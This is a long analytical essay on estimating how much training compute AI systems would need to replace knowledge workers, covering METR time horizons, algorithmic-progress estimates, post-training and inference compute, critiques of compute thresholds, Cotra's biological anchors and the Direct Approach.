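The slope of 0.694 is suspect because later models had better methods as well as more compute. GPT-5 used only about five times as much training compute as GPT-4. At that slope, the horizon would have risen from 4 minutes to 12, but it rose to 214. The informal analysis includes this caveat and gives the example of Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, which had a much longer horizon than GPT-3.5 with roughly the same training compute. In the same analysis, a model's release date predicted its horizon better than its compute did.

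A short calculation shows how large the bias can be. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds k units of capability, better methods add m units a year, and the compute of leading models grows by g orders of magnitude a year. A line fitted to those leading models has the slope

s = k + m/g

Suppose k is 0.39, the average within the Llama generations, and g is 0.7, which is growth of five times a year. Ho and colleagues put m at about 0.3, with a wide margin of error. These values give a slope of 0.82, more than twice the true effect of compute. Ho and colleagues found a slope of only 0.51 across all models, probably because their data included small recent models as well as large old ones, which weakens the link between compute and date. Adding release date to the regression does not reliably correct the slope, because when compute and date nearly always rise together, the data contain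 little information about how much each contributed.

Whitfill and colleagues partly defend using the combined trend. If the compute needed to test new ideas is the main limit on research, better methods are themselves a product of compute. Growth in task length would then stay proportional to growth in compute, and a forecaster could use the past ratio without separating the effect of compute from that of better methods. Using OpenAI's projections of its spending, they calculated that slower compute growth would delay a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033.

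Their argument assumes that research labour, whether by people or AI, is not the main limit. Recent evidence from Anthropic casts doubt on that assumption. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR investigation published in November 2026. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If that is right, the relationship between capability and compute changed within a year, and a line fitted to earlier models would underestimate the capability of Anthropic's newer ones.

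The bias is harder to judge because the informal analysis had no compute estimates for o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 or Claude 4, which were among the most capable models of their time. Several of them relied heavily on reinforcement learning. One reader pointed out that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also used reinforcement learning and do have estimates, lie above the line through the older GPT models. Another reader expected the slope to change once developers spent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining.

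A combined slope can still help forecast when a milestone will be reached if methods and compute keep improving together at their past rates, but it cannot show how much compute the milestone requires, because that depends on the developer's methods.

### Whether equal multiples are equal steps

All these calculations treat a tenfold increase in task length as the same amount of progress wherever it occurs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In METR's formula, difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the line to bend, and their formula predicted success on unseen tasks better than METR's.

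Difficulty barely changed for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, then rose steadily again. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's four-minute horizon is near the start of the flat stretch, so later models could lengthen their horizons with relatively little gain in ability, which may have made the fitted slopes too steep. The step from one hour to 167 hours begins above the flat stretch but ends far beyond the 30-hour tasks in the data. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising at the same rate beyond that length.

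The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis, allowing for failed attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error in GPT-4's horizon alone would change the compute figures in the table's last column by 0.5 to 0.8 orders of magnitude.

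Task lengths also depend on whom METR times, and its testers are skilled but new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming jobs to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and AI performance matched the contractors' times better. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer 167 hours would take an experienced employee 9 to 33 hours. To match a full month of that employee's work, a system would need a further 1.0 to 1.8 orders of magnitude of compute, even on the favourable slope from the informal analysis.

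### Whether ability has one dimension

Placing a milestone at a single point on a compute scale assumes that a model's abilities rise together, and a good deal of evidence supports this. Kwa and colleagues found that models tended to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.73. Ho and colleagues' single number explained 81% of the variation in scores on tests that more than 40 models had taken. It also predicted METR's horizons better than most individual tests did. When the researchers dropped tests at random and repeated the analysis, the estimated rate of progress stayed close to 0.55 units a year.

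Nguyen and Fithian calculated an ability score for each AI system from its successes and failures, without converting it to hours. Once rescaled, the scores almost exactly matched METR's original time horizons. This also suggests that METR's chart tracks general software ability well, even if its labels in minutes and hours are unreliable.

Some of this agreement arises because the data runs from GPT-2 to o3, and the newest models are better at nearly everything, so almost any two abilities will be correlated. Differences are clearer between models of similar overall strength. Claude models did better than their single score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI that found a second dimension in the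 same data. He called it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

For knowledge work, the more important difference may be between tasks that a computer can mark and tasks that call for judgement. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, than on tidy ones of the same length. Scores on both kinds improved at similar rates, however, which suggests that models could come to do the messier tasks too, but later.

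The tasks METR added in November 2026 produced a larger gap. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is easiest to use where software can check the answer, so models may improve faster at coding and mathematics than at work like this. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tests are also biased towards clear-cut problems, because they need to be marked automatically.

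Outside software, the time a task takes people may not be a useful measure of its difficulty. Mertens and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and Fithian, found that it predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR found the same for questions about videos. In those areas, a system that can do most one-hour tasks may still fail many ten-minute ones, so no single task length describes what it can do.

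## How better methods, post-training and inference change the scale

A milestone does not keep its place on a compute scale. As developers find better designs, data and training procedures, they can reach the same performance with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although better data may account for much of it. Forecasters allow for it by using effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by the researcher Anson Ho, defines as

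effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

The efficiency gain is how many times more compute older methods would have needed to reach the same result. If methods improve by a factor of r each year, the gain after t years is r^t, and a milestone that once required R operations requires R/r^t. At r = 3, a training run in 2026 achieves what would have taken 27 times as much compute in 2023.

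To measure r, researchers hold performance fixed and track the compute needed to reach it. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI rebuilt popular open-source image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). That is a factor of 1.7 a year, and it lowers the compute needed for AlexNet's accuracy from 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to about 1.1 × 10¹⁶.

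This measurement is unusually clean because the designs were public and the models took little compute to retrain. Even so, a different method gives a different rate. In 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to published computer vision results and found that the compute requirement halved every nine months, or fell by a factor of 2.5 a year.

### Estimates for language models

Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain GPT-4 with each year's methods, so researchers have to use whatever models developers have released to estimate how quickly methods for language models improve.

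For their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues gathered the losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia articles and an older collection of text. They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law but let each parameter and each training token count for more in later years:

effective parameters = N × e^(a × years)

effective data = D × e^(b × years)

They then looked for the growth rates, a and b, that best explained the losses. Compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add. If better methods doubled each of them every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months. Their central estimate is also 8 months, or growth by a factor of nearly 3 a year. The 95% interval is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to factors of 5.3 to 1.8 a year.

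The formula assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date, which is false. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high. The study also covers only pretraining.

In their 2025 study, Ho and colleagues used their joint capability scale instead of loss. They assumed that capability = k × ln(compute) + b, where k is the effect of compute and b is the quality of the methods. Three generations of Llama models gave an average k of 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The yearly gain is therefore

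e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

Because k is small, dividing by it magnifies any error in k. Using only Llama 2 gives a factor of 4, and using only Llama 3.1 gives a factor of 20. The full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each of several score levels, he found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. He estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 16 a year based on the median line, or 57 based on an average weighted by his confidence in each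 line.

The individual lines ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 30,000. The steepest began with Grok 3. About a week after its release, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less estimated compute. xAI had probably used its compute inefficiently, since methods did not improve that much in a week. But when Scher dropped Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. His overall guess is a factor of 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

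| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Period | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7× | – |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on text | 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.8–5.3× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Joint capability score | to 2025 | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Artificial Analysis score | 2023–2025 | 16× (median), 57× (weighted average) | 2–200× around a guess of 20× |

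These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher studied catch-up, or how quickly developers can match an existing result with less compute. Catch-up is faster than progress at the frontier because followers know the goal is reachable and can copy methods and train on the leader's outputs. Test scores also include gains from post-training that loss on text does not capture.

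Other choices Scher made also raise his figure. He picked the most efficient model at each level, so models whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated tend to determine the trend line. He scored reasoning models at their highest effort, which attributes to training some gains that come from longer answers. The index also includes newer kinds of tasks, such as using software tools, that hardly anyone trained models for in 2023.

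*The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates a factor of 3 a year, but from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has guessed about 4 for training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares these lower figures and argues that their closeness doesn't confirm them, because they describe different processes. Ho's own best guess in the Epoch AI essay, with post-training included, is a factor of 10, probably between 2 and 50.

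### GPT-4's position after three years

GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The estimates differ widely on how much compute a model of the same ability would need three years later.

| Yearly fall | Compute for GPT-4's ability in March 2026 (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-2's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.8 × 10²³ | 410 times |
| 6× | 9.7 × 10²² | 51 times |
| 16× | 5.1 × 10²¹ | 2.7 times |
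| 60× | 9.7 × 10¹⁹ | one-twentieth |

The top and bottom rows are almost four orders of magnitude apart. The bottom row would mean that someone could match GPT-4 with a twentieth of the compute used for GPT-2, which nobody has demonstrated. Scher's own data give a less extreme estimate near GPT-4's level. GPT-4 scores 21.5 on the index, and his trend line for the compute needed to score 20 falls by a factor of 8.6 a year, which gives 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. All these figures are based on average test scores, and the smallest model known to have passed the whole bar exam is still GPT-4.

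Including algorithmic progress makes the step from AlexNet to GPT-4 larger, but it brings the projected date of a second step of the same size forward by only a year, from 2035 to 2034. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the total efficiency gain implied by the 2024 study at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. On that estimate, GPT-4 used 4.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP of effective compute by 2012 standards, and the step from AlexNet grows from 7.65 to 12 orders of magnitude. But effective compute also grows faster than training compute. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows by 1.1 orders of magnitude a year and would complete a second 12-order step in 2034.

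Counting better methods as extra compute hardly changes the forecast date, because it increases both the step between milestones and the rate of growth. If growth stays steady, a second step of the same size takes about as long as the first, whatever unit is used. A forecaster who repeats the step is in effect assuming that the next milestone will take another decade, and measuring the step in powers of ten adds little to that assumption.

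### Gains that depend on scale

Effective compute works as a single multiplier only if better methods help small and large training runs equally. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models and swapping individual components between old and new versions. Most changes reduced the compute needed for a given loss by less than a factor of 2. The separate gains multiply to a factor of 21.7, but all the changes combined gave only 7.9.

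The gap between network designs, however, widened with scale. The team compared the Transformer, the design behind the GPT models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale of notable models in 2023, the trend implies that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. The Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and data, which also matters more in large runs, adds a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain in efficiency.

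At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period might be only about 20-fold. Progress in language modelling would then have lowered the compute needed for a milestone near 10²² FLOP by 3.5 orders of magnitude, but for one near 10¹⁶ FLOP by only 1.3. Applying a single multiplier to both would misplace at least one of them, and the distance between them depends on the year of comparison.

Scale-dependent gains also make the past rate of algorithmic progress unreliable for forecasting. If developers keep training current Transformers with more and more compute, the models' efficiency relative to the LSTM will keep growing by about 63% a year even if nobody invents anything, but their efficiency relative to the dense Transformer (the standard form without separate experts) won't grow. A forecaster who multiplies growth in compute by this efficiency growth counts part of the effect of compute twice.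 Erdil made a similar objection to Aschenbrenner's forecast. If money or electricity limits the size of training runs, this part of algorithmic progress will slow down too.

The evidence comes from very small models, with at most 29 million parameters. The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result at 2023 scale is an extrapolation of about five orders of magnitude. Few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs well, and better settings might narrow the gap. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two trends by 25% in either direction, the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain. However, Epoch AI points out that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent gains cannot explain.

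### Gains that depend on the task

Better data may explain more of that recent improvement, since architectures have changed surprisingly little. Ho notes that a tenfold efficiency gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two designs are fairly similar. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for gains that more compute doesn't explain. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered, rewritten and artificially generated text, much of it aimed at the skills they want.

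In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the effects of data and model changes separately. They compared GPT-2's model recipe with that of OLMo-2, a recent open model. They also compared a 2019 text collection of about 9 billion tokens with a much larger and more carefully filtered one from 2025. The results suggest that better data contributed far more than changes to the model, though Patel and Han call this a naive interpretation. Gundlach and colleagues report smaller differences between data collections, finding that most historical web collections are within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency.

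Training data aimed at one skill lowers the compute needed for that skill and may do little for others. The web has plenty of practice questions for the bar exam, but few offices publish a year of a manager's decisions with a record of which ones were right. Better data could therefore move the bar exam far down the scale while leaving much of knowledge work where it was.

Measured rates of progress vary across tasks. A 2021 study cited by Ho and colleagues found that the amount of practice game-playing and robot-control programs needed to reach a fixed score halved every 5 to 18 months. According to Epoch AI, training models to reason before they answer improved results on tests such as GPQA and MATH about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but that figure covers only science and mathematics. Leading models are still stronger in some areas than others. On the version of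 the capability index shown in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads overall with 166 points but scores 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167.

### Small models trained on larger ones

In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of Google's language model BERT and took 3% of the compute to train. It needed BERT's outputs to learn from, so the two models together took 103% of BERT's compute. A scale that counts only each model's own training leaves out BERT's share and makes DistilBERT look more than thirty times as efficient as BERT.

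Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their 2025 estimate for this reason. Scher included them, arguing that if the question is how soon a second developer can match an existing model, that developer can use the existing model as a teacher. Developers rarely say which models they have distilled, so nobody can apply either rule reliably.

Ho and colleagues' choice makes more sense for the first system to reach a milestone, because no earlier system of that ability exists to learn from. Distillation lets developers reach known abilities with less compute, but it does not by itself make the best models more capable. The fast catch-up rates can therefore help estimate how cheap an automated knowledge worker would become after someone had built one, but they are a poor guide to how much compute the first one would need.

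*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in the cost of running models to distillation. The technique was invented once, but it can keep lowering that cost for as long as developers keep building better teacher models.

The scale also leaves out compute used outside the final training run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a 2026 analysis which found that final runs account for a minority of companies' research and development compute. A developer that uses a lot of compute on experiments may find a recipe that makes its final run small, and the scale then counts only that run.

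### Post-training and the case of GPT-5

Until 2024, pre-training on text used nearly all of a model's training compute. Reinforcement learning has since become a major source of ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year, but outperforms it on a range of tests. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training for a smaller model.

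GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but scores 0.56 units higher on Ho and colleagues' capability scale. At the average rate that scores rise with compute within a Llama generation, that gain would take about 28 times as much training compute, or 1.4 orders of magnitude.

The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis claims in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training and reinforcement learning alone drove 18 months of gains. OpenAI has not published the training details that would confirm or refute this. If this is true, the rise from GPT-4o's 1.77 to GPT-5's 2.65 happened without a new pretraining run on text.

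A complete count of training compute would include reinforcement learning, but developers rarely disclose how much compute they use for it, so Epoch AI considers the rate of progress in post-training an open problem. For particular techniques, Davidson and colleagues found in 2023 work summarised by Epoch AI that one post-training improvement was usually equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 5 to 30. Those multipliers apply only to the tasks studied, and combining two techniques may give less than the product of their multipliers, as Gundlach and colleagues found in component tests for pretraining.

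Pretraining still matters. Post-training can make a model much more capable than its pretraining compute would predict, but only if pretraining has already made the model capable enough to benefit. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would have been wasted on a model as weak as GPT-2. It also expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5, so the reversal in 2025 may have been temporary.

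### Compute spent on answering

Training compute also leaves out the work a model does when someone uses it. Answering needs only the forward pass of the training calculation, so

inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

A model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens, and 2 × 10¹⁶ if it first reasons for 100,000. The extra work can turn a failure into a success without any change to the model. Suppose it solves a problem in 10% of attempts, the attempts are independent, and it can recognise a correct answer. Its chance of at least one success in n attempts is

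1 − (1 − 0.1)ⁿ

which is 65% for 10 attempts and 99% for 44. This works best where software can check the result, as with a program or a formal proof. For a business plan, someone would have to read all 44.

Game programs balanced training compute against inference compute long before language models did. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) note in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* that IBM's Deep Blue examined more than 100 million chess positions a second. AlphaGo examined far fewer because it had learned in training which moves were worth examining. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, played much better with search than without it, so its strength came from both training and inference, but the scale counts only training compute.

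Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose analysing training and inference together. Their theory treats a model's work on a task as a search across a network of skills. Training determines which skills the model has, and inference determines how long it can search. They derive that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of inference compute, as researchers have observed. They also show how reasoning can produce a sudden gain on tasks where increasing model size alone had stopped helping. A developer that considers only training might therefore build a large model when a smaller one with more inference compute would do the same job at lower cost.

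Adding inference compute to the training total, the simplest way to include it, would obscure its effect on what a model can do. An answer that uses 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP is negligible next to a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, although that inference may determine whether the model succeeds. A billion such answers use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as GPT-4's training, but that total reflects how much people use the model rather than how capable it is.

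A milestone would be more informative with two coordinates, training compute and inference compute per task. Different combinations of the two can reach the same milestone, so it would become a curve. Scher argues that inference can be left out because its cost per task is usually small. In one study he cites, a language model produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. That may be cheap enough for an attacker, but an employer deciding whether to replace a worker will compare the running cost with a wage.

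### Hooker's case against compute as a proxy

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) draws many of these points together in a critique of rules that use training compute to identify risky models. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set one of 10²⁶. Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a fixed number. Her argument is about regulation, but it also applies to a milestone placed at a fixed number of FLOP.

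Hooker's main evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has over 20 times as many parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best average score among those with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She credits better data, fine-tuning, distillation and tool use, most of which add little or nothing to the FLOP count. She also notes that two models can have identical FLOP counts even though only one has had safety training.

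Some of Hooker's comparisons rely on parameter counts and are weaker when measured in training compute. Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion, so Falcon used about 5 times as much compute. Llama 3 8B still outperformed it with less compute, but the difference is 0.7 orders of magnitude on a scale that spans more than ten. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study also found that growth in compute contributed more than better algorithms to the improvement in language models between 2012 and 2023. Hooker grants that FLOP counts have practical advantages, since they do not depend on the hardware and cloud companies could estimate them.

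Supporters of compute limits accept that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but argue that regulators can lower their thresholds to match. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, cites annual reductions of between 3-fold and 60-fold and concludes that thresholds must come down. It acknowledges that this cannot go on indefinitely, because compute limits would become unworkable if a single consumer graphics processor were enough to train a dangerous model. Regulators would also need to know how fast requirements are falling. To keep pace over three years, they would have to lower a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to 3.7 × 10²³ at the slow rate, and to 4.6 × 10¹⁹ at the fast one.

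Hooker prefers a threshold that moves automatically, set at a percentile of the models released each year, and an index that combines compute with several measures of what a model can do. Such an index might sort models more accurately, but it would be of little use for predicting how much compute an unbuilt system needs, because capability can only be measured on a system that exists.

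## Theoretical estimates of the compute needed to replace knowledge workers

All the measurements so far come from existing systems, none of which can do all of a typical knowledge worker's job. Theorists have tried to estimate how much training compute a machine would need to match something that already works at a human level, such as a brain or a body of human writing.

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) traces the idea of forecasting AI progress from computing power to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec projected human-level AI for around 2010, according to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Moravec considered when computer hardware would match the brain, whereas later work estimates how much computation it would take to train a system with comparable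 abilities.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Transformative AI (TAI) would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and Cotra has in mind a rise in economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. This milestone is close to replacing knowledge workers but not identical. A system could transform the economy while people still did some office jobs, and Cotra expected systems much weaker than TAI to automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid work, including customer service calls, scheduling and routine coding.

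She starts with the brain, which she estimates does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Because engineers' designs are probably less efficient than those of evolution, she assumes that a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of human-speed thinking. Most of her estimates then use the formula

training compute = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

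Cotra calls the seconds per example the effective horizon length, which is roughly how long a model has to act before it can find out whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while one that learns to run a company might wait years. The number of examples depends on the number of parameters. In the neural networks of 2020, parameters rose roughly in line with computation, so Cotra assumes the model has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the connections in a human brain.

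If each example lasts 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, and training takes 10¹⁴ examples, one for every three parameters, the total is 10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 32,000 seconds × 10¹⁴ examples, or about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. That is Cotra's median for a medium horizon, between 17 minutes and a week and a half. Her median is 10³¹ FLOP for a short horizon, from one second to 17 minutes, and 10³⁸ FLOP for a long one, typically about a year.

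Cotra calls horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. Training would probably mix short and long examples, and a small share of long ones can account for most of the compute. In one of her illustrations, a fixed fraction of the training examples covers the shortest skills, the same fraction of the remainder covers skills ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. Lowering that fraction from 80% to 20% raises the average example length from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, and the training compute by a factor of about 150,000.

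Cotra considered three other anchors. The lifetime anchor assumes that a machine could learn about as efficiently as a child. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, does 10²⁴ FLOP in total. (Cannell's later figure for a human is ten times higher because he assumes the brain does 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.) Cotra multiplies 10²⁴ by 1,000 to get 10²⁷ FLOP, partly because AI systems need far more experience than people do. GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, was trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of play.

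The genome anchor assumes that the essential part of a mind is small enough to fit in human DNA, which holds about 750 million bytes. Cotra gives the model that many parameters but keeps the brain-sized computation and a horizon of years, which produces a median of 3 × 10³³ FLOP. She doubts that engineers could design such a compact system, because nobody had trained a mouse-sized network to pick up new video games as quickly as people do. She calculates that engineers with that ability could have trained one for about $2 million.

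The evolution anchor counts all the computation in animal nervous systems since neurons first appeared, about 600 million years or 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Cotra assumes that an average of 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and, because most were tiny, that each performed as much computation as a roundworm, about 10,000 FLOP per second. Together they performed 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period.

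### How Cotra combined the anchors

Cotra turned each anchor into a probability distribution, then reduced the probability of values that experience had already made unlikely. AlphaStar had used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. If that much compute were enough, she reasoned, some company would already have built transformative AI. She therefore assigned no probability to values below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10²⁸. She then weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them.

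| Hypothesis | Median training compute (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The weights, added from the top row down, reach 50% in the middle of the medium-horizon row, so half the probability lies below roughly 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. This figure is approximate because the distributions overlap. All the figures are for 2020 methods, and Cotra expected better methods to lower them.

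The medians span 13 orders of magnitude, and Cotra acknowledges that the weights are personal judgements. She puts the chance that the compute in the long-horizon estimate, or less, would be enough at 80%, but says someone else might reasonably put it at one-third. Barnett and Besiroglu object that the report has many free variables and makes no predictions about intermediate milestones, so nobody can check the method before the final result arrives.

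The lifetime anchor can be checked against existing models. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. If methods had improved threefold a year since 2020, training an equally capable model with 2020 methods would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or about 12 times the anchor's median. Yet neither Grok 4 nor any later model has brought economic growth anywhere near 30% a year. This doesn't refute the anchor, which has a long upper tail, but Cotra's own argument from AlphaStar now removes much more of the anchor's probability than it did in 2020.

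### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu, then both at Epoch AI, tried to estimate the compute needed without using the human brain as a reference. Their method, the Direct Approach, assumes that a model is at least as competent as an expert if nobody can tell its writing from the expert's. They use scaling laws to estimate how much compute a model would need to pass as human over a long text.

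A judge could read a text one token at a time to work out whether a person or a model wrote it. Each token is slightly more likely to come from one than from the other, so each adds a little evidence. For an ideal judge reading human text, the average evidence per token equals the model's loss minus the unavoidable loss, which even a perfect model would have. If the model's loss is close to the unavoidable loss, the judge needs many tokens to tell the model's writing from a person's.

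A judge who wants to be 90% sure needs odds of nine to one. On the natural-logarithm scale that researchers use for loss, those odds are 2.20. A judge who stops there is still wrong one time in ten, so the average net evidence is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20, or 1.76. Real judges miss much of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply by a slowdown factor:

tokens needed ≈ slowdown × 1.76 ÷ (loss − unavoidable loss)

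With the corrected scaling law, Chinchilla's loss is 0.157 above the minimum, and an ideal judge could identify its writing after 11 tokens. Epoch AI assumes a human judge needs 53 times as many tokens, the median estimate from a poll of its staff. A human would therefore need about 600 tokens, or roughly a page. Ten times more training compute would raise this number to about 900.

Barnett and Besiroglu suggest that to replace a researcher, a model should be able to pass for one over the length of a scientific paper. Epoch AI puts the average paper at 5,600 tokens, but its staff's guesses for how long a model would need to pass as a researcher range from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a midpoint of about 21,000. The compute required depends on which version of the scaling law one uses.

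| Text needed to detect the model | Compute with the original constants (FLOP) | Compute with the corrected constants (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,600 tokens | 9 × 10³⁰ | 1.7 × 10²⁹ |
| 21,000 tokens | 5 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10³² |

The correction to the scaling law, made a year after Epoch AI's estimate, lowers the compute requirement by a factor of about 50 in the first row and 180 in the second. The staff poll's range for the slowdown factor, from about 10 to 290, has a larger effect. With the original constants, every tenfold increase in the required text takes 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute, so the poll's range moves the answer by nearly five orders of magnitude in either direction.

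The usual summary of the Direct Approach is too narrow. In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), the podcaster Daniel Filan quoted a range of 10³⁰ to 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP for a system about as capable as people. Barnett and Besiroglu's full distribution was wider. It initially gave noticeable probability to amounts below 10²⁵ FLOP, which developers had already used, so they had to adjust it, as Cotra had adjusted hers.

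Barnett and Besiroglu present their result as an upper bound because imitating human work is harder than doing the work competently. A Go program can beat every human player without playing like one, and a report can be useful without reading as though a member of a particular profession wrote it. Epoch AI calls the bound "soft" and allows for this by multiplying its distance above 10²⁵, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, a fraction chosen by judgement. A bound of 10³² therefore becomes an estimate of 10³⁰.

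The bound could also be too low. It assumes that the scaling law holds over many more orders of magnitude than anyone has tested, and that a law derived from models trained on ordinary web text applies to scientific work. A model might also pass for a scientist over 5,600 tokens and still fail at a year-long project, because a finished paper shows little of the work behind it. To estimate the compute needed for such projects, a forecaster should choose a longer text, which raises the estimate steeply.

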